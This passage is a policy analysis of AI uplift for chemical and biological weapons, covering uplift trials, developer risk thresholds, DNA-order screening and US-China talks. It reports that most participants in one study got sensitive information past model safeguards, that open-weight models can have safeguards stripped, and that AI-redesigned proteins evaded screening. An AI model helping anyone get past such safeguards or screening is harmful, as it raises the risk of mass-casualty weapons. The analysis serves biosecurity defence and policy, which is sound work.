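CWC members must declare certain chemicals and facilities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit sites to check the declarations. The BWC has no inspectors. In 2025 a working group on strengthening the BWC began drafting concrete text, but procedural disputes stopped it from adopting a final report, according to SIPRI. The treaty's members also failed to agree on anything substantial at their annual meeting.

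The United States has proposed that AI could help fill the gap, and in 2025 it encouraged other countries to join an AI verification initiative. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that software could search genetic data for signs of unusual engineering. SIPRI (2026) considers using AI to monitor laboratory activity and sort exports that have both civilian and military uses. Such tools could help analysts get through more data, but they can't provide access to a laboratory that a government keeps closed. The same lack of access is why nobody can check who controls a nuclear launch.

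Inspections have limits for chemical weapons too, because they focus on physical things. An inspector may find a production line, but has no right to read a company's chat logs. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which 15 experts wrote after a year of work, warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture once people can design a substance with software and have a remote laboratory make it. It calls for the OPCW to list warning signs, such as unusual patterns of questions on chemistry platforms, but acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

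### What beginners achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and the best language models of the time, and the other half could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the results.

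The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted every participant. The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive and growing, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group managed to do. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance, to 2.62.

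The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and a beginner could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from text. By the end, people who had AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more confident that it would have helped them.

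The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the main measure. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have detected a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and companies have released several generations since.

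About one in fifteen beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks with neither AI nor a teacher. The share is small, and these people had a good laboratory, but lack of training alone does not stop everyone.

### Larger effects at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect when beginners worked only on computers. Across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than beginners using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

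Earlier studies of written work had found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that an OpenAI test with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and that an exercise by RAND, a US research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Both used models that are now several generations old. The review explains the newer results by suggesting that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

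A newer trial adds only a little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. The developers compared the help given by their model, Beam, with that given by Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and concluded that neither gave novices material help. But the test had few participants, one of whom was a strong outlier, and covered a single virus. A sample like that can show that a huge effect is unlikely, but it can easily miss a moderate one.

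Even a moderate effect could matter, because many people might try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups make a serious attempt at a weapon and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, this rises to about 13%. If AI also gives ten more groups the confidence to try, it rises to about 25%. The trials can't measure how many more people would try because of AI, since researchers assign the participants to attempt the task.

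### Evidence on chemical weapons

The largest study to include chemical weapons is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some had only internet search, and some planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

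The researchers counted uplift as material only if the difference was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard. For chemical weapons, the model did not improve the science in the plans. It gave some practical help when people revised a plan, but not enough to meet the standard.

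| Result for plans that people made with AI | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over internet search | No | No |
| Share in which experts rated the AI's teaching as expert level | 69% | 19% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |

The model was apparently much better at teaching chemistry than biology, yet people who used it did not write better chemical plans than people with a search engine. Perhaps they could already find most of what they needed online. Or the standard may have been too strict, since a model that helped greatly with new plans but not at all with revisions would not meet it. The experts were also grading written plans, and nobody knows how well such grades predict success. Gupta and colleagues add that after Amazon changed the model before wider release, it no longer exceeded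 their thresholds in any field.

In chemistry, specialised programs are a concern as well as language models. The OPCW's experts describe programs that propose new molecules or work out how to make a known one. In one study, researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, and it generated tens of thousands that it predicted would be very poisonous. Making any of them would still require the ingredients, equipment and skill. The OPCW's experts concluded that AI can make a synthesis easier to plan. They cited no trial in which people with AI did better at the physical work, and none appears to exist for chemical weapons.

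### What AI developers say about their own models

AI companies use their own scales to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, uses two levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because the model still has weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. It released the model with extra biological safeguards.

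A model reaches CB-1 if it gives significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make, obtain and use a known weapon, according to MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's judgement on a slightly earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Reaching that level seems to conflict with the laboratory trial, in which AI gave beginners little measurable help. This may be partly because the newer models are better. Anthropic may also be acting out of caution, since treating a model as dangerous requires less evidence than showing that it is.

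The judgement on CB-2 is harder to assess from outside. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR wants outsiders to develop new tests and assess the risks independently, and says the newest automated CB-2 test it knows of dates from May, several models ago. Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated one for new chemical and biological weapons.

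OpenAI first put a model in its "High" category for biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels differently, so "High" and CB-1 are not interchangeable.

A little evidence also comes from real use. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). That is far from proof of a weapons project, but these users were scientists, while most of the trials tested beginners.

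### Six conditions that helped the nuclear promise

Six conditions helped make it easy to promise human control over nuclear launch decisions. The table gives a judgment on whether each condition also holds for AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons.

| Condition | Nuclear launch | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Yes: nine governments | No: many firms and open projects offer AI chemistry tools | Partly: a few companies build the strongest general models, but anyone can download others |
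| State monopoly | Yes | No: a sect made and used nerve agent in the 1990s | Not a secure one: states ran the largest programmes, but skills and equipment are spreading |
| A practice to affirm | Yes: leaders already decide | Yes: a ban with inspections | Yes, but a weaker one: a ban without inspections |
| One moment of decision | Yes: the launch order | No: many separate steps | No: many separate steps |
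| Little cost | Yes | For governments' own conduct, but not for limits on tools that industry uses | For governments' own conduct, but not for limits on tools that medical researchers use |
| Leaders' own interest | Strong: they keep their authority | Weak: the harm is local, and some leaders have wanted the weapons | Fairly strong: an epidemic could reach their own country |

The number of parties depends on whether governments or companies make the promise. The BWC has 189 members, and eight states remain outside it, including Israel, Egypt and Syria, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. But only a handful of companies build the strongest general AI models, and six of the largest American ones already discuss chemical and biological risks in a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. That number is as manageable as the nine governments with nuclear weapons.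 A promise by these companies would help less with chemical weapons, because chemists also use specialised tools from many suppliers. The OPCW found that some suppliers barely check who their users are, and that people can run some of the programs on their own computers. Biologists have specialised tools too, so chemical and biological risks differ only in degree here.

Governments have never had a monopoly on chemical weapons as they have on nuclear ones. Members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. No private group is known to have built a biological weapon capable of starting an epidemic. This may be more because it is difficult than because it is illegal, and AI might make it easier. Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material that governments guard, so better advice alone is not enough.

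Chemical and biological weapons best meet the condition of existing practice. In one respect they meet it better than nuclear weapons do, because the bans on them are legally binding, while the promise of human control over nuclear launches is only political. No state today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to use them. SIPRI found that the BWC's anniversary in 2025 confirmed the strength of this norm, but also the difficulty of turning it into working institutions. The OPCW supports the chemical ban with inspectors and laboratories, so a promise on chemical weapons would have more to build on. However, governments would be affirming that they do not make these weapons, and they have no comparable long-standing practice of controlling what information AI gives the public.

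The biggest difference is probably that an AI-assisted chemical or biological attack involves no single decision like a president's approval of a nuclear launch. The chemical and biological plans in the Amazon study ran from obtaining materials through production to release of the agent, and participants who had the AI model could ask it for help at any stage. Each question might look innocent on its own, and an attacker could put it to several models. The closest equivalent to the president's approval is a company's decision to release a model, which is a clear event for which someone is responsible. But that decision comes long before any attack, and the company has to judge what millions of strangers might do.

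How much a promise restricts lawful work also depends on who makes it and what it covers. A government that promised not to use AI for biological weapons would give up nothing lawful. Limits on what AI will answer restrict more, because a person who wants to stop a virus asks many of the same questions as one who wants to spread it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes extra safeguards on Fable, the version for general use, that block certain tasks in areas such as biology, including some that a legitimate researcher might want done. In chemistry, such limits would affect a large industry that uses AI to find new materials and cheaper processes.

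Leaders also have less personal reason to care about this promise. A president who lets software decide on a launch loses some of his own power, but he loses none when a chatbot answers a student's question. He still has an interest in preventing an attack, but he can more easily leave that work to others. That interest is stronger for biological weapons, because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. Chemical weapons mostly harm people near the place of release, and international investigators found that Syria's former government used them on its own population even after it joined the CWC.

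### Where the problems overlap

The contrast with nuclear command is not absolute, because governments as well as private groups and individuals can seek banned weapons. The Soviet Union and Iraq both had biological programmes despite the BWC, and a government that tried again could use AI. Much as with nuclear weapons, its leader would give the orders, and other countries would have trouble seeing what its software does. Trials with beginners are a poor guide to this danger because a state programme would have trained staff, money and its own laboratories. AI could still save such a programme time, or replace a few experts it could not recruit without attracting attention.

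Nuclear weapons also have an acquisition problem, which the promise on human control does not address. A government could keep every launch decision in human hands and still have to worry about nuclear smuggling. The nuclear scenario in the Amazon study involved a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border. The AI model gave no meaningful uplift in that scenario either.

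Automated laboratories are the overlap most likely to grow. At a cloud laboratory, a customer sends digital instructions and the provider's robots do the physical work. RAND has identified 15 organisations that offer this. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The OPCW's experts say the most automated systems are still mainly in advanced research centres, but are becoming cheaper to run and easier to use remotely. AI has so far helped beginners far more with computer work than with laboratory work. If machines do the laboratory work, beginners' lack of practical skill will protect the public less.

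Human control means something similar in such a laboratory and in a missile warning centre. A laboratory employee can be in the loop or only on the loop. In either role, an employee who sees only the software's summary of an order adds little, for the same reason that an officer adds little by confirming a single alarm. But no missile is on its way to the laboratory, so the employee can spend a day checking who the customer is and what the substance is for.

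## What would a comparable promise on chemical and biological weapons say, and would it work?

The closest match to the nuclear promise would require a responsible person's approval before an AI system orders or makes dangerous biological or chemical material. Part of the biotechnology industry already works this way. The rule would keep that one decision under human control, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. A promise to make AI developers prevent such help would address that danger more directly, but it would be much harder to agree on and has little in common with a president's promise to keep his own authority over nuclear launches.

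Two other promises are simpler to write. Governments could promise that people will control any use of chemical or biological weapons, but this would damage the existing bans. Or they could promise not to use AI to develop these weapons, but this mostly repeats what the treaties already require.

### Human control over use

The most literal copy of the Lima sentence would read, "People will control any decision to use chemical or biological weapons." But CWC members have already promised never to use chemical weapons, and BWC members agreed at their 1996 review conference that using biological weapons violates that treaty, although its text does not say so. A promise about who decides on use would suggest that some decisions to use these weapons are acceptable.

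For much of the twentieth century, many governments claimed the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy used chemical or biological weapons first, and they reserved that right when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The later treaties were meant to end that exception, and a promise of human control over the use of these weapons would seem to reopen it.

The Seoul Blueprint avoided a milder version of this problem by including a clause about a world free of nuclear weapons. That works because human control of nuclear weapons can be an interim arrangement until governments give them up. Biological weapons have no such interim period, because BWC members may not possess them at all. The OPCW confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons stockpiles.

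If a government promised to keep humans in control of its own chemical or biological weapons, it would be admitting that it had violated a treaty by having them. It would gain nothing from a general promise that didn't refer to its own weapons, because releasing nerve agent automatically is already as illegal as releasing it deliberately.

### Restating the bans for AI

A government could instead promise: "We will not use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons." This would be easy to sign, because it concerns the government's own conduct and would not restrict any lawful activity. But the treaties already ban developing these weapons with any tool.

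Restating the ban could still be useful if it settled a doubtful case. The BWC bans the development of biological weapons but does not mention research, and it allows work on defences. A military laboratory might use an AI model to design new toxins, explain that it wants to know what to defend against, and never make any of them. Other governments would have trouble telling whether this was defence or the start of a weapons programme. BWC members are already supposed to report on their defensive programmes every year, though only about half do. They could agree to include AI design work in those reports, which would go a little beyond repeating the ban.

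They could also do this at the next BWC review conference, due by 2027. Past review conferences have regularly confirmed that the treaty covers new scientific developments. However, the conference decides by consensus, so a single government could block the sentence, as Russia did with human control at the NPT conference.

A new political commitment on AI might imply that the chemical and biological weapons treaties do not cover AI, or that their binding duties are now voluntary. Governments could avoid this by wording the commitment as "reaffirming" that the treaties' bans apply whatever tools people use.

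More seriously, such a promise would do little to reassure governments that already suspect the one making it. American officials have accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia has accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine, and in 2022 the UN Security Council rejected its request for an investigation. If all three governments signed the same promise, their signatures would not show which of them were honest.

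### Trump's plan to check the biological ban

In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as quoted in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also planned a meeting with world leaders. The proposal was unexpected because the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001 and had opposed a formal verification system ever since.

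Specialists disagreed about how to respond to the proposal. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary published on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and finds little substance in what he said. Fluegel, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, advised the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opportunity.

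Fluegel's advice makes sense if American opposition was the main obstacle. But members had disagreed about access to laboratories long before anyone proposed using AI, and the speech did not end their working group's deadlock that year. There seems to be no public description of what data Trump's system would use or who would run it.

In the speech, Trump proposed using AI to enforce the biological weapons ban, which is different from limiting what AI may do. He rejects most international regulation of AI, but he was willing to present himself as the ban's defender. An American statement that began with the ban would therefore have a better chance than one that began with regulating AI.

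### Approval before anyone ships or makes the material

The promise closest to the nuclear one would say that a responsible person must approve before an AI system orders or makes dangerous biological or chemical material. No single question to a chatbot is equivalent to a launch order, but someone who wants a weapon also needs material. At some point a supplier has to ship it or a machine has to start making it, and somebody can refuse to let that happen.

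Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already have such a step. Before they make and ship the DNA a researcher has ordered, their software compares its sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a match, an employee with scientific training reviews the order and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for it. In 2009, leading companies formed a consortium whose members follow a common procedure.

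Governments have been slower to make this compulsory. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. It also covered the makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

Voluntary screening has had large gaps. In an FBI-approved test, researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. AI may also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that AI programs could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.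 The protein study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

The word "responsible" is the most important one in the promise, because a rule that required only "a human in the loop" would let attackers approve their own orders. In nuclear command, the human in the loop is the leader whom the state trusts with the decision. Here, the person instructing the AI system may be the attacker. The approval therefore has to come from someone independent of the customer, such as an employee of the supplier or the automated laboratory.

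An example with invented numbers shows what this employee could add. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, and ten come from people who want a weapon. Software flags 1% of the innocent orders and 90% of the dangerous ones. Employees must then examine about 10,000 orders to find nine dangerous ones, so nearly every flagged order is innocent, much as nearly every missile alarm has been false. But an employee has days rather than minutes to check an order, and can telephone the customer's university. If employees catch 90% of the flagged dangerous orders, they stop about eight of the ten, and two get through.

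That result depends on every supplier taking part. If one large supplier does no screening and the attackers know it, all ten can order there. The nuclear promise is very different, because a president who keeps human control makes his own forces safer even if no other country does the same. A country that screens DNA orders gets much less protection if its residents can buy from a country that doesn't.

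The promise would also work less well for chemicals than for synthetic DNA. A genetic sequence often reveals what the customer is making, while many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses and far more suppliers. Governments already control exports of the most worrying ingredients, so they could start by requiring human approval when an automated laboratory makes a chemical on the CWC's lists. This would not cover new, unlisted substances.

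The promise might be better without any mention of AI, like the 2022 nuclear wording. A supplier often cannot tell whether a person or a program placed an order, and the material is equally dangerous either way.

### A duty on AI developers

The promise that best fits the main worry would be "We will require AI developers to prevent their systems from helping anyone make chemical or biological weapons." It would cover advice as well as materials, but governments would be promising to control companies rather than themselves.

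Besides its clause on weapons of mass destruction, REAIM's Seoul Blueprint already calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors, but it says these measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. Developing countries have long made a similar demand about biotechnology, and they would probably want the same reassurance in any new promise.

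In May 2024, at a separate AI safety summit, also in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. China took part but did not sign. At the same summit, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to set limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

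Scientists have asked for firmer limits. Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing in March 2024 said that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples of possible limits included a ban on AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction and a ban on delegating nuclear launches to AI. They noted that the United States and China had already accepted the second in principle. This is one of the few documents to cover both subjects, but it does not argue that an agreement on one would make an agreement on the other easier.

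Governments could not reliably keep a promise to "prevent" AI models from helping attackers, because no developer can guarantee that a model will never do so. They would have to settle for something like "test for this ability and take effective precautions", and then agree on how much help is too much. OpenAI and Anthropic use different thresholds, and two rival governments would be unlikely to find it easier to agree on one.

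American policy is also moving in a different direction. In September 2026 Bessent opposed protecting AI companies from liability, saying they "need to take responsibility for themselves" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The government's reviews of new models are voluntary, though officials reserve the right to step in if a company goes ahead despite safety concerns (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts can act only after the harm is done, and even a very rich company could not pay for the damage from an epidemic.

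Models that anyone can download are the hardest part of such a promise. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models of this kind were perhaps 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and came "without guardrails". Beijing could easily see a rule against them as an attempt to hold back its companies. Some American companies release such models too, so objections would not come only from China.

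Outsiders could check a good part of this promise, which they cannot do with the nuclear one. Foreign experts cannot look inside a nuclear command post, but they can question a public AI model or download an open one and test it. They could not test models that a company keeps for itself or lets only a government use. They would also have to keep the most revealing tests secret, because a published list of dangerous questions that a model answers would help attackers.

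### The four promises against the six conditions

The table compares each of the four against the conditions that helped the nuclear promise. The last row is a judgement of how much protection each would add.

| Condition | Human control of use | No AI in state weapons programmes | Human approval of orders | Duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Perhaps, but none would admit to having the weapons | No, though each government can act alone | Partly: fewer suppliers for DNA than for chemicals | Partly: few companies build the strongest models |
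| State monopoly | No | Yes, over its own conduct | No | No |
| A practice to affirm | None that is lawful | Yes: the two treaties | Partly: mostly voluntary DNA screening | Partly: company policies and the 2024 statements |
| One moment of decision | Yes | No | Yes: shipping or making the material | Only the release of a model |
| Little cost | No: it weakens the bans | Yes | Mostly for DNA, less so for chemicals | No |
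| Leaders' own interest | Only for a leader with a secret arsenal | Fairly strong for biology, weak for chemistry | Fairly strong for biology, weak for chemistry | The same, but it conflicts with the wish to lead in AI |
| Added protection | None | Little | Some, if most suppliers take part | Potentially the most |

The six conditions measure how easy a promise is to make, so the promise not to use AI in state programmes meets them best even though it adds little protection.

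Requiring human approval of orders placed with suppliers is the best compromise for biological weapons. Some suppliers would have to change what they do, but the requirement builds on a procedure that others already follow. The case for it is weaker for chemical weapons, where governments might achieve more by improving existing export controls and inspections.

### Did the United States and China discuss this in 2026?

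American officials say their talks with China covered biological misuse of AI by non-state groups. The Chinese government does not appear to have confirmed this, and neither side seems to have mentioned chemical weapons.

At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Such a protocol could cover biology, but the worry at the time was that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos model against the financial system.

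In September, Bessent negotiated with Vice Premier He Lifeng for twelve hours in New York, and the next day he said the two sides would work on shared protocols for the main threats. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that these included the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors. In another report of his remarks that day, *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, the quotation ends with cyberattacks and doesn't mention biology. But according to Brown's summary, Bessent again mentioned biology in October, when he told Axios that the talks had covered non-state groups that might use AI for "cyber or biological threats".

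The subject then seems to have disappeared. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* does not list biology among the outcomes of the Washington summit. The Chinese readout that Lonergan quotes says the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which is broad enough to include biological weapons but does not name them. The Straits Times' reports on Bessent's 10 November speech and his remarks after Shenzhen do not mention biology either.

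So biological misuse was probably on the agenda in September, at least for the Americans, but no published agreement included it. A specific proposal might do better, such as a request that both countries' DNA suppliers check their customers. He Lifeng could accept or refuse that request, whereas officials can discuss "biological threats" indefinitely.

### Are small agreements first steps or distractions?

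Supporters of small agreements think such agreements build habits of cooperation, because officials get to know each other, learn what the other side means by its words and have a reason to meet again. Sullivan hoped the Lima sentence would be a foundation of this kind. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, made a similar point about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He said the two countries might want to start with "something relatively easy", which could also build trust. He considered AI much harder.

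Critics reply that leaders have limited time and may spend it on the easy case. They can then announce a success while the hard problem remains, and the public may believe it has been dealt with. The Trench made a similar complaint about Trump's speech. TechRadar pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen agreement on military AI, although some headlines suggested the question was settled.

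No one seems to have argued for or against the specific idea that a nuclear promise would lead to one on chemical and biological weapons. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is a better test of it than anything mentioned in the work cited here, because the convention's negotiators also chose to start with the easier case.

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, because a ban that included chemical weapons would take much longer to negotiate. The Soviet Union and many other states objected that this would leave chemical weapons without a comparable ban. They accepted a separate ban in 1971, and the BWC opened for signature in 1972. Article IX required its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. Those negotiations led to the CWC, which opened for signature in 1993 and includes the inspections that the BWC lacks.

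Supporters of small steps can fairly claim this as a success, though it took 21 years, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in that time. Critics have an equally good example in the same treaty, the BWC. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological programme after signing it, while many Western officials assumed the ban had largely dealt with the problem.

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests is similar. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. It ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, which removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But reducing fallout was worthwhile even without a complete ban.

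These cases suggest two ways to reduce the risk that a first step achieves nothing. One is to write the next step into the agreement, as the negotiators did in Article IX. The Lima statement has nothing like this, so it required no follow-up once Biden left office. The other is to choose a first step that reduces some of the danger on its own. Unlike another statement about human control, screening DNA orders would do that even if the United States and China never agreed on anything else about AI.

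The worry about false comfort is stronger for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. People can do little about an unsafe launch system even if they know it is unsafe. But if health ministries believe that AI companies have the biological danger under control, they may spend less on outbreak detection and vaccines, which protect people whether or not an attacker used AI.

### What governments could copy

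The nuclear promise affirms restraint that already exists, and governments could copy that approach. The United States and China could each reaffirm that the BWC and the CWC apply to weapons developed with AI. Neither would be admitting to anything or accepting a new limit on its companies, and the shared statement would give them a basis for a more specific one about approving orders.

The United States and China could also issue parallel statements instead of negotiating a treaty. Biden and Xi each published the Lima sentence in their own readout, so no parliament had to approve it and no third country could block it. A similar method has worked for chemical and biological materials. Since 1985 the members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that now includes more than 40 countries, have agreed on common lists of sensitive goods, and each member controls their export under its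 own laws. China is not a member, so it would probably prefer a new arrangement with Washington to joining. A bilateral arrangement would still leave out suppliers in Europe and elsewhere unless their governments issued matching statements.

The nuclear sentence also gave officials a clear subject to discuss, and DNA orders would do the same for a first meeting. Officials could compare which sequences their suppliers check for and who decides on a suspicious order, then discuss what happens after a refusal. At present, a customer refused by an American supplier can try a Chinese one the next day, and vice versa. Either government could make that harder by warning the other through the incident channel the two agreed on in September.
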